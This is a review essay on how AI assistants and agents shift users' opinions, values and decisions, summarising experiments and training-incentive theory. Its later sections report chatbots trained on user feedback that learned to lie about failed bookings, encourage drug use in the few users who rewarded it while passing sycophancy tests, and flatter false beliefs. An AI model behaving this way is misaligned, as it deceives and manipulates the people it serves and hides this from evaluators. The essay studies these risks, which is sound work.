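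A warning leaves the user to find the bias, which is difficult when each suggestion looks reasonable by itself and the bias lies partly in what the assistant never suggests. Writers may also accept a distortion because it comes with something they want. When Röttger and colleagues had a model write several versions and chose the one predicted to stay closest to the writer's position, the exaggeration of writers' opinions fell by 55%. But the writers came across as less clear and less confident, and the share who preferred the AI paragraph fell from 59% to 49%.

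A notice about the AI's values did change how people wrote. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, repeated Agarwal and colleagues' tasks with 149 Indians and Americans. Some participants first saw a chart of GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international values survey, such as how important family, work and religion are. People who saw the chart took 24% of their text from the assistant, compared with 36% for those who didn't, and wrote essays that resembled one another less.

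This worked in only one of three versions. When participants first answered the same questions themselves, or saw their own answers beside the AI's, the assistant's share of the text did not fall significantly and their essays did not become more varied. The researchers had expected the side-by-side comparison to work best, so the successful version needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

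Gao and colleagues also measured how much text people accepted, not what they believed afterwards. Since people in the *Science Advances* study changed their opinions without accepting any suggested text, a warning that reduces copying might not stop opinions from changing. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help, so that he at least knows where the idea came from. This fits what is known about the mechanism, but neither warning experiment tested it.

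### Better texts, less variety

If an assistant offers similar words to everyone, their texts can each improve while becoming more alike. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, which found that generative AI increased individual creativity but made the resulting work less diverse. In Röttger and colleagues' study, readers found AI-assisted paragraphs clearer and more informative, but their impressions of the writers became more alike on 22 of 29 measures.

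This happened partly because the assistant changed weaker writing most. Writers who had seemed unusually unsure came across as about 18 points more confident with its help, while those who already seemed very confident gained less than 3. Some of this levelling helps people. For example, readers were much more likely to take assisted writers for native English speakers, which could benefit people whom employers would otherwise judge by their English. But it also means that readers learn less about who wrote the text.

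AI suggestions resemble one another partly because of the models themselves. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, a review of earlier research, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) conclude that post-training is the most consistently identified cause of narrower output.

AI assistance doesn't always make writing less varied. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, people who used the chatbot only for information or advice wrote essays about as varied as those of people who had no chatbot. But these users chose to use it this way, so the result may partly reflect the kind of people they were.

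Whether autocomplete reduces variety also depends on whether one measures it within essays or between them. Agarwal and colleagues found that autocomplete increased the variety of words within each Indian participant's essay, bringing it up to the American level. But the Indians' essays also became more similar to one another, as did the Americans'.

### When the model helps choose spoken words

Speech brain-computer interfaces couple a person and a language model more closely than any email program. Their estimates of the sounds a user is trying to make are noisy, and several sentences may fit them about equally well, so many systems also consider which sentence a person would be likely to say. In simplified form, the system chooses the sentence $w$ with the highest value of

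$$P(x \mid w)\,P(w)^{\lambda}$$

Here $x$ is the recorded brain activity, $P(x \mid w)$ is how well that activity fits the sentence $w$, and $P(w)$ is the probability the language model assigns to the sentence. The number $\lambda$ sets the language model's influence, and the model has no influence when $\lambda$ is zero.

Suppose a man tries to say "I feel bitter". The brain signals favour "bitter" over "better" by three to one, but the language model gives "I feel better" 20 times the probability of "I feel bitter". With $\lambda$ at 1, the odds are 20 to 3 in favour of "better", and the synthetic voice says the opposite of what he meant. If he usually said ordinary things, favouring common sentences would correct many more errors than it caused, and the errors it caused would come mainly when he had something unusual to say.

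Researchers usually score these systems by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the person intended. "I feel bitten" and "I feel better" would each count as one error in three words, but a nurse would probably question the first and believe the second. A language model can therefore lower the error rate while making the remaining errors harder for listeners to notice. A man who has no other way to speak may have to correct the sentence through the same system that got it wrong, while the woman writing to her manager can delete "excited to accept" with a keystroke.

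## How advice and delegation change judgements and value priorities

Suppose the woman with the job offer asks an assistant to help her think the decision through. The assistant selects which considerations to raise, so it could change her value priorities (the relative weights she gives to her career, her father and whatever else she cares about), even if it writes nothing for her and recommends nothing. She could also rely on AI more by asking what she should do, sending a reply that the assistant wrote, or letting an agent handle the whole matter.

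### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) looked for such a change in 200 US adults. Participants read three real dilemmas from Reddit. After each, they wrote advice for the poster and filled in a values questionnaire. In one dilemma, which resembled the woman's, the poster could take a better-paid, more senior job in another city or stay in the city that they and their partner preferred. Another came from an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship whose stepfather wanted him to study law. The third came from a 23-year-old who had arranged to move out, although his family depended on him for half the rent and for the care of a younger sibling.

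Nobody used AI for the first or last dilemma. Before writing about the middle one, 150 participants talked with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash for up to ten minutes. The models' instructions, which named no values, were to act as a "thinking partner" without advocating any value, recommending an action or settling the dilemma. The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed text of about 350 words in the same chat window and could not reply. The researchers had compiled this text from the same three models' summaries of the considerations.

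The questionnaire, which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed, consists of short portraits of people who care about different things. Respondents rate how much each person resembles them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Because some people give high ratings to everything, the researchers subtracted each participant's average rating before calculating a score for personal focus:

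$$\frac{4\,OC + 3\,SE}{7} - \frac{5\,CO + 5\,ST}{10}$$

Here $OC$ is openness to change, $SE$ is self-enhancement (achievement and power), $CO$ is conservation (security, tradition and conformity) and $ST$ is self-transcendence (concern for others). The numbers 4, 3, 5 and 5 are the number of portraits that measured each. A participant whose ratings averaged 4 for the $OC$ and $SE$ portraits and 4.5 for the $CO$ and $ST$ portraits would score −0.5, which means slightly more weight on social values than on personal ones.

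All the groups began on the social side, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47, and the three that talked with a model moved to the personal side. Compared with the control group, personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT (d = 0.51), 0.38 with Claude (d = 0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (d = 0.37), where d is the shift divided by the standard deviation of the starting scores. A d of 0.5 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 69th percentile. Most of the increase was in self-enhancement, the importance participants attached to getting ahead. Their ratings of concern for others barely changed.

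After the last dilemma, the differences from the control group were close to zero and no longer significant. About two-thirds of this narrowing came from the AI groups moving back, and the rest from the control group, which drifted towards personal focus throughout. Even a brief shift could matter to someone who replies to her manager straight after the conversation, because her decision will outlast the change in her priorities. However, the researchers did not score which option participants recommended, so the experiment can't show whether the shift changed anyone's advice.

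The participants moved in the same direction without detectably becoming more alike, just as people who all walk ten steps north stay the same distance apart. Their priorities still differed as much in direction, and their advice was as varied as the control group's. Autocomplete, by contrast, made essays more alike. The difference may be that these participants wrote all of the advice themselves. They reused words and ideas from their own conversations, but each conversation was different. The study could easily have missed a small convergence, though. Schwartz arranges values in a circle, and the researchers could reliably detect a reduction in the spread of people's directions only if it was at least about 23 degrees. By the last dilemma, participants in the AI groups also differed less in how strongly they favoured some values over others.

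The control group read the same dilemmas, answered the same questions and saw AI-written considerations, so none of these can explain the difference. But the comparison can't show that the difference came from talking with a model in particular. Ten minutes of talking with a friend or writing in a notebook might have had the same effect. Participants who had a conversation spent about four minutes longer on the dilemma and usually wrote at least five messages, so they had more time and reason to reflect. The live models could also raise new considerations, whereas the fixed text shown to the control group only restated those already in the dilemma.

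Rahman and colleagues suggest that the direction of the shift reflects the models' own WEIRD values. That would fit Jeripity Venkata's finding that models give more individualist advice than most populations' survey answers would suggest. But how much of a model's language participants adopted did not explain how far their priorities moved, so it is unclear how the model's values would have influenced theirs. Alternatively, people may tend to side with someone under pressure from relatives when they think about the situation for longer. This explanation would be more likely if participants who spent the extra minutes thinking alone shifted just as much.

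### Chatbots told to change a moral judgement

An assistant that takes a side can change what people think of a particular case. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people, with an average age of 23, through the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated eight situations, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the situation again.

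For four of the situations, the chatbot had hidden instructions to change the participant's rating. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot brought up mitigating factors, such as the person's motives or the pressure they were under. If it was below 5, the chatbot brought up possible harms and neglected duties. For the other four, it made small talk, such as about whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all the situations again.

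| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants liked the persuasive chatbot about as much as the other one and found it no more convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants did not notice the influence, although these ratings are only indirect evidence. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently.

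The paper also describes the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not significant. The evidence that the effect lasted is also weaker than the evidence for the immediate effect. When people repeat a rating, very high answers tend to fall and very low ones tend to rise, because extreme answers are partly due to chance. The chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would tend to move anyway. To check for this, the researchers separated the small-talk situations that participants had first rated above 5 from those they had rated below 5. Neither set changed significantly during the five minutes, so the immediate effect looks real. But two weeks later, the ratings that had started above 5 had also fallen, so some of the lasting leniency would probably have appeared without any persuasion.

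Small talk is also a weak comparison because it doesn't test the effect of discussing the situation with a chatbot that doesn't argue for a side. Chatting about pets doesn't change moral judgements, but Rahman and colleagues' experiment suggests that such a discussion might also have some effect.

The two experiments measured different things, so their findings on how long influence lasts are compatible. Teng and colleagues asked about the same eight situations each time, and a participant may remember an argument about a particular manager for weeks. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new portraits each time, so their questionnaire could detect only a more general change. The woman could keep a new opinion about her duty to her father long after her overall priorities had returned to normal.

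### Accepting an answer without checking it

People often want an answer instead of a discussion. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish cognitive offloading, in which a person keeps control of the reasoning, from cognitive surrender, in which they give it up. The woman is offloading if she has an assistant calculate her pension under each option and then weighs the figures herself, but surrendering if she asks which option is right and adopts the reply as her view without evaluating it.

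To measure how readily people surrender, Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. They used seven puzzles in which a wrong answer tends to come to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o beside each puzzle, but were free to ignore it. Hidden instructions, chosen at random for each puzzle, made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

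The first experiment involved 359 people, a third of whom had no chatbot.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Participants without a chatbot had an average confidence of 65 on a scale from 0 to 100. Those with one averaged 77, and their confidence did not fall significantly when it happened to give them more wrong answers.

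Averaged over correct and wrong advice, participants with the chatbot still solved more of the puzzles than people working alone, about 51% compared with 46%. Based on the figures in the table, access to the chatbot would improve accuracy as long as its advice was right more than 36% of the time. A normal chatbot would usually be right much more often than that on such puzzles, so some of the extra confidence was reasonable. But people seldom noticed when the chatbot was wrong.

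In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Those without a chatbot solved 33%. Those who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71% when it was correct and 12% when it was wrong, so a good assistant can make up for a lack of time, but a bad one makes accuracy much worse.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for participants without the payments and feedback. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 46% with the payments and feedback and 31% without them. People with the same payments and feedback scored 64% on a puzzle without the chatbot, so the wrong advice still lowered accuracy considerably.

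These experiments recorded only participants' answers, so someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and was persuaded by it would look the same as someone who copied the answer. Participants also rejected wrong answers more often than correct ones, so at least some of them were checking. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a better system can be the best choice, but they regard AI as a third system of thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports their argument that this system now influences decisions as much as the other two, a claim too broad for experiments with seven puzzles to establish.

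In another set of experiments, people could decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, participants without AI answered "I don't know" 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask the model for advice.

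In a later experiment that also measured confidence, access to AI reduced correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. When participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they asked the AI slightly less often and answered more accurately. But they still declined to answer only 2% of the time, compared with 21% for people with the same stakes and no AI. The effect also occurred when the AI's answer appeared automatically. With no money at stake, people who saw it said "I don't know" 1% of the time, compared with 35% for people without AI.

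Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants couldn't have known that in advance, and chatbots often answer questions about films correctly. The researchers found that newer models got most of these questions right fairly often. The results are therefore better evidence that people misjudge an AI's reliability than that they defer to it irrationally. They also show that people treat having an answer as a reason to stop being unsure.

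Both sets of experiments used questions with correct answers, so participants could in principle discover their mistakes. The woman can't check a recommendation about her father this way, and she won't see how the option she rejects would have turned out. Payment and immediate feedback, which helped most in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, have no obvious equivalent for such a decision. However, people may defer less when a question is about their own lives, and experiments with puzzles and film trivia provide little evidence about that.

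### Losing the skill needed to check

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers. This pattern did not appear in the second experiment. If ability does protect people from following wrong answers, an assistant that keeps them from learning will also make its later mistakes harder for them to catch.

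Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, studied this kind of loss among students using ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving objects on the screen. Chatbots should mainly affect word problems, while changes in the platform or the students should affect both types.

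The researchers analysed 3.2 million records of students working on problems between 2015 and 2025. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems, relative to graph problems, fell by 27% among college students and 31% among high-school students. It fell by 9% in middle school and did not detectably change among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who presumably had less access to chatbots. In the platform's college placement tests, students also became faster at word problems when unsupervised, but not when supervised. If they had just become more efficient, they should have been faster in both cases.

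The supervised tests also included occasional extra questions that the software assigned at random. On these, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students would previously have solved a problem, about 53% would solve it now. The estimate comes from 6,698 answers and is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. A change in teaching or in the ability of new students is unlikely to have made results worse under supervision and better without it.

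The records don't show which students used AI, so the evidence is indirect. An experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Rismanchian and colleagues cite, supports the same explanation. Among about 1,000 students practising mathematics, those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than those without access, but 17% worse in a later exam when they could no longer use it.

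Neither study tested whether students could spot an AI's mistakes. But they would need the lost skill to do so, because a student who can't turn a word problem into an equation will have difficulty noticing that a chatbot has used the wrong one. The equivalent for personal decisions is less clear. Someone who regularly asks an assistant what to do might get worse at working out what they want, or might learn from its questions, and results from mathematics can't show which.

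### What people hand over in real conversations

Experiments can show that advice affects people, but not how often people hand over their judgement to AI in everyday use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models read and rated the conversations, and the researchers worked with statistics and summaries of groups of similar conversations.

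The researchers looked for signs of situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Losing a skill does not automatically count. Someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not less empowered by this definition, but someone who can no longer tell what matters to them is. The researchers rated each conversation for its potential to cause three kinds of distortion.

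| Kind | What creates the potential | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant could give the user false beliefs or strengthen them | Flattering agreement with what the user already believes |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the assistant | Verdicts on someone's character, such as calling a partner "toxic" |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values | Complete messages, ready to send |

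All three could affect the woman's decision. An assistant might agree too readily that her father is coping well. It might declare that her sense of duty is only guilt, and she might believe it. Or she might send the acceptance it wrote, even though she had wanted more time to decide.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. The other two severe kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis in the user's life, and vulnerable users were more likely to have conversations with the potential for distortion.

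Potential for distortion was much more common in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The share was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. An average over all uses is therefore a poor measure of the risk to someone who mainly asks for personal advice.

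Users in these conversations usually sought the assistant's judgement actively. They asked whether they were wrong, whether a partner loved them and what they should say next, and they rarely objected to the answers. In one group of conversations, the assistant wrote romantic messages word for word, with emojis and instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending, and users kept returning for the next message. The potential for reality distortion often grew during a conversation because users built on each confirmation. In conversations about moral verdicts and scripts, the potential for distortion more often stayed the same.

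The researchers describe about 50 cases in which users regretted sending messages to romantic partners, former partners or relatives that the assistant had drafted or helped them write. They said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These remarks seem to be direct evidence that the messages did not express what the senders valued, though some people may have disowned a message because it led to a rejection or an argument. People also regret messages they wrote themselves, and the study has no comparison to show whether using an assistant makes regret more likely.

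The researchers found signs that action distortion had actually occurred in 0.018% of conversations and reality distortion in 0.048%. They found no clear case of distorted value judgements. These figures probably miss many cases, because users who come to regret a decision may never return to the conversation to say so, and users whose values have changed may not see the change as a problem. Most users who had adopted false beliefs continued to hold them.

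The much larger figures for disempowerment potential do not measure actual harm. A doctor who controls a patient's treatment has the potential to disempower them, but good advice can leave the patient better able to act on their own values. Similarly, an assistant might give a moral verdict that the user would have reached after careful thought. A transcript rarely contains enough about a person's values to distinguish such cases from harmful ones. The ratings are also approximate. On a four-level scale from none to severe, more than 95% of the language model's ratings were within one level of a human's, so it could still rate a moderate case as severe.

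Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time in a separate set of conversations, which users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to them. Different users may have started giving feedback, or people may have come to trust the assistant with more personal matters.

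Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Some of these ratings may have been justified, since a clear answer can be a relief and people sometimes have good reasons to defer. But a user can rate a message before finding out how its recipient will react. In the experiments, too, people's opinions of the AI were a poor guide to its influence. Rahman and colleagues found that participants' ratings of a model did not predict how far their priorities shifted, and Teng and colleagues' participants liked the persuasive chatbot about as much as the one that made small talk.

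### Agents that choose for the user

Someone can read a message drafted by an assistant before sending it, but an agent can act before the user knows there was a choice to make. Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment covers actions taken on a person's behalf, so an agent could disempower its user by choosing something that doesn't fit their beliefs or values, without changing either.

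In Sun and colleagues' experiments on models' own choices, the models favoured premium products for treats. A shopping agent with the same tendency might spend considerably more on headphones if its user happened to mention that they were a reward for a hard week. Some users would be happy with that, but others would have wanted the cheaper pair.

Attitudes to risk are another likely source of bad choices. When offered gambles, GPT-5.2 nearly always went by the average payoff. Suppose an agent that does the same is booking a flight for a user who has a 15% chance of having to cancel. An ordinary ticket costs $200 with no refund, and a flexible one costs $250 with a full refund. The flexible ticket would cost $212.50 on average, so the agent buys the ordinary one. A user who hates losing money might gladly have paid the extra $12.50 on average to avoid the risk of losing $200.

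The model didn't choose on behalf of a particular user in either of these experiments, so they can't show how well an agent would adapt to one. An agent might buy the flexible ticket if told that the user dislikes risk. But the user would have to think to say so before the agent started, and might not learn from the confirmation email for an ordinary ticket that a flexible one had been available.

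## Why training can reward an assistant for changing its user

An AI can learn to change what people want even if nobody intends it to. Developers train it to earn high scores, and the scores often depend on how people react. It can get a better reaction by giving people more of what they want, or by changing them so that they want what it already provides. Training reinforces whichever approach scores higher. An AI has an influence incentive when it scores best by changing the person it serves.

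### Preferences that can change

An assistance game treats what a person wants as unknown but fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. They extend the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of the states the world can be in, the agent's possible actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. Their version, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, adds the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes any preference, belief or emotion that affects how they judge the AI's actions:

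$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t) \qquad\qquad R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the probability that action $a_t$ takes the world from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ and the person from cognitive state $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$. $R_\theta$ is the score that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ would give that step. A person can therefore score the same action differently after changing their mind.

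People also change without AI. The woman with the job offer may come to care less about promotion as her father grows frail, whatever her assistant does. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare an AI's behaviour $\pi$ with a policy of doing nothing, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$. The AI influences the person if

$$P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

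where $H$ is the number of steps. This definition is neutral, since a good teacher also changes how pupils would otherwise have developed. It is hard to apply outside a model, because nobody knows whether the woman would have asked her brother, a colleague or no one if she had had no assistant.

### Why influence pays from the third step

In the paper's main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. By Bob's original standards, showing him one costs 100 points. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and by his altered standards each later one earns 100. Suppose that doing nothing scores zero, and that the AI's score at each step comes from Bob as he is at that step. Showing him conspiracy theories for $H$ steps then earns

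$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

The AI loses 100 points over one step, breaks even over two, and gains 100 over three. After ten steps it has earned 800 points, although by Bob's original standards the total would be −1,000. An AI that maximises its total over three or more steps will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Its designers may only have wanted to keep him satisfied, and he would say that he was. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems which maximise clicks over time have much the same objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

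The numbers don't show whether the influence is wrong. The same numbers could describe a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. Most people would approve of the piano teacher and not of Bob's AI, but they must base that judgement on something other than the mathematics.

### Why the original preferences are not a safe standard

One remedy is to score every step by the preferences the person had at the start. The AI would then not try to change the original Bob. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers measured his preferences, the AI would keep feeding him conspiracy theories and draw him back if he lost interest, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". Measuring his preferences again later may not help, because he would still be asking for the theories.

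Scoring by the original preferences can also change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he scores every step at −10.

### Why the planning horizon does not settle it

An AI's horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count in its objective. With a horizon of one or two steps, Bob's AI cannot increase its reward by influencing him. A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes more steps than the horizon covers.

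But a short horizon can leave out the costs of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but later reduces users' trust in the recommendations, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will always choose it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Longer horizons bring back Bob's problem. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a person with two possible cognitive states, where the AI can cause a permanent switch from one to the other. If the AI can earn a higher average reward per step after the switch than without it, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. For example, a change that loses 1,000 points at first and then gains one point per step raises total reward if more than 1,000 steps follow. Developers can remove particular incentives to influence the user by adjusting the horizon, but no single horizon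 removes them all.

### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts when preferences change.

| Objective | How it scores the AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's preferences at that step | Rewards creating preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Every step by the preferences the person ends with | Ignores all earlier objections |
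| Initial reward | Every step by the starting preferences | Entrenches them, or makes the person miserable for their sake |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had without AI | Gives no credit for improving on that course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the AI may not alter how preferences develop | Often permits only inaction |
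| Myopic reward | By the next step alone | Still allows clickbait, and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone must choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Excludes anything that some reachable set of preferences rates below inaction, then picks an option that none of the rest improves on for everyone | Often permits only inaction |

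Final reward is the most permissive. Under it, Bob's AI would influence him even with a horizon of one step, because Bob gives the score after he has been converted. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the preference training of chatbots, in which people judge an answer after reading it. The answer can therefore flatter or persuade them before they score it.

ParetoUD goes to the other extreme and requires unambiguous desirability, meaning that no version of the person would have been better off without the AI. In Bob's case, the AI can only do nothing, because the two Bobs disagree about every other action. An assistant for the woman with the job offer might also have to withhold advice if anything it said would suit either her ambitious self or her dutiful one, but not both.

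These proofs show that each objective can fail, but they use invented people with known preferences. They don't show how malleable real people are, or whether ordinary training would find the high-reward strategies.

### What models learned from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on user feedback would lead a chatbot to manipulate its users. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play its users and rate its replies. They then trained the chatbot towards the replies with good ratings and away from those with bad ones, and repeated the process over several rounds.

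Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Some users said they were tempted by drugs or violence and gave good ratings for encouragement, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions, and to say that a booking had gone through when it had failed and the user couldn't see the error. Other users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers had set up the simulation so that those who tried it had a good experience and gave better ratings later, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks when talking to unsure users.

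In another version, only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving the rest good advice. The problem would barely have shown up in an average over all users. On standard tests for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) and toxic language, the chatbot often scored no worse than before training.

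The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also used a second model to remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

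The smoking conversations come closest to Carroll and colleagues' framework, because the chatbot got better ratings by changing what the user did. In the therapy-like conversations, it mostly exploited wishes users already had. Each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and produced no more harm than the short horizons did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can learn to exploit flawed ratings, but weak evidence that they will learn to reshape someone's preferences over months.

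No real users took part, and the researchers designed the flawed ratings. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of real users who rate this way would be enough. This is plausible because Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could disempower them. But simulated users are a poor guide to how a longer conversation develops. In *PRISM-X* (2026), simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real people were less sycophantic. When real people talked to models, sycophancy on one side tended to increase it on the other, but models became less sycophantic when simulated users became more so.

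El and Zou (2025) later found similar side effects in a simulation where models competed for an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, they trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. For social media posts, one model's win rate against its untrained version rose by 7.5 percentage points, while the share of its posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Disinformation in the other model's posts fell. When real people compared pairs of product descriptions, they preferred the trained model's version in 56% of 925 comparisons. So what a model learns from a simulated audience can carry over to people, at least for sales.

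### How preference training can increase agreement

An assistant can often please someone just by agreeing with them, without changing their mind. Such sycophancy is closer to the lock-in of Bob the conspiracy theorist, because it protects a person's existing views from correction.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training increases it. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of that training. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with probability $p$ before training. In the idealised case, the probability changes by

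$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers, $m_0$ is the same average over correcting ones, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. As before, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour. If the model agrees 20% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 0.1 more than every correction, and $\beta$ is 0.1, training raises agreement to 40%. If corrections score 0.1 more instead, agreement falls to 8%. If the model never agrees with the false belief, training has no tendency to amplify. Because $m_1$ and $m_0$ are averages of exponentials, a few flattering answers with very high scores can outweigh many good corrections.

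Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreeing with a user's false suggestion higher than correcting it. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Preference training can therefore make a model more accurate on most questions but more sycophantic on a large minority.

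The preferences behind such scores show a limited bias toward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) compared the answers people preferred with the alternatives in three public datasets. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common result. The margins were often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. A reward model trained on such data could still learn to favor agreement in general.

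Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that developers can reward flattery by accident. They asked Claude to write scoring rules for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rule for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". They then trained a small model on 20 such rules, and separately on rules that favoured the opposite qualities. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first set and 36.9% with the opposite set. The researchers had picked qualities likely to increase it. When they picked qualities at random, some increased it and others reduced it.

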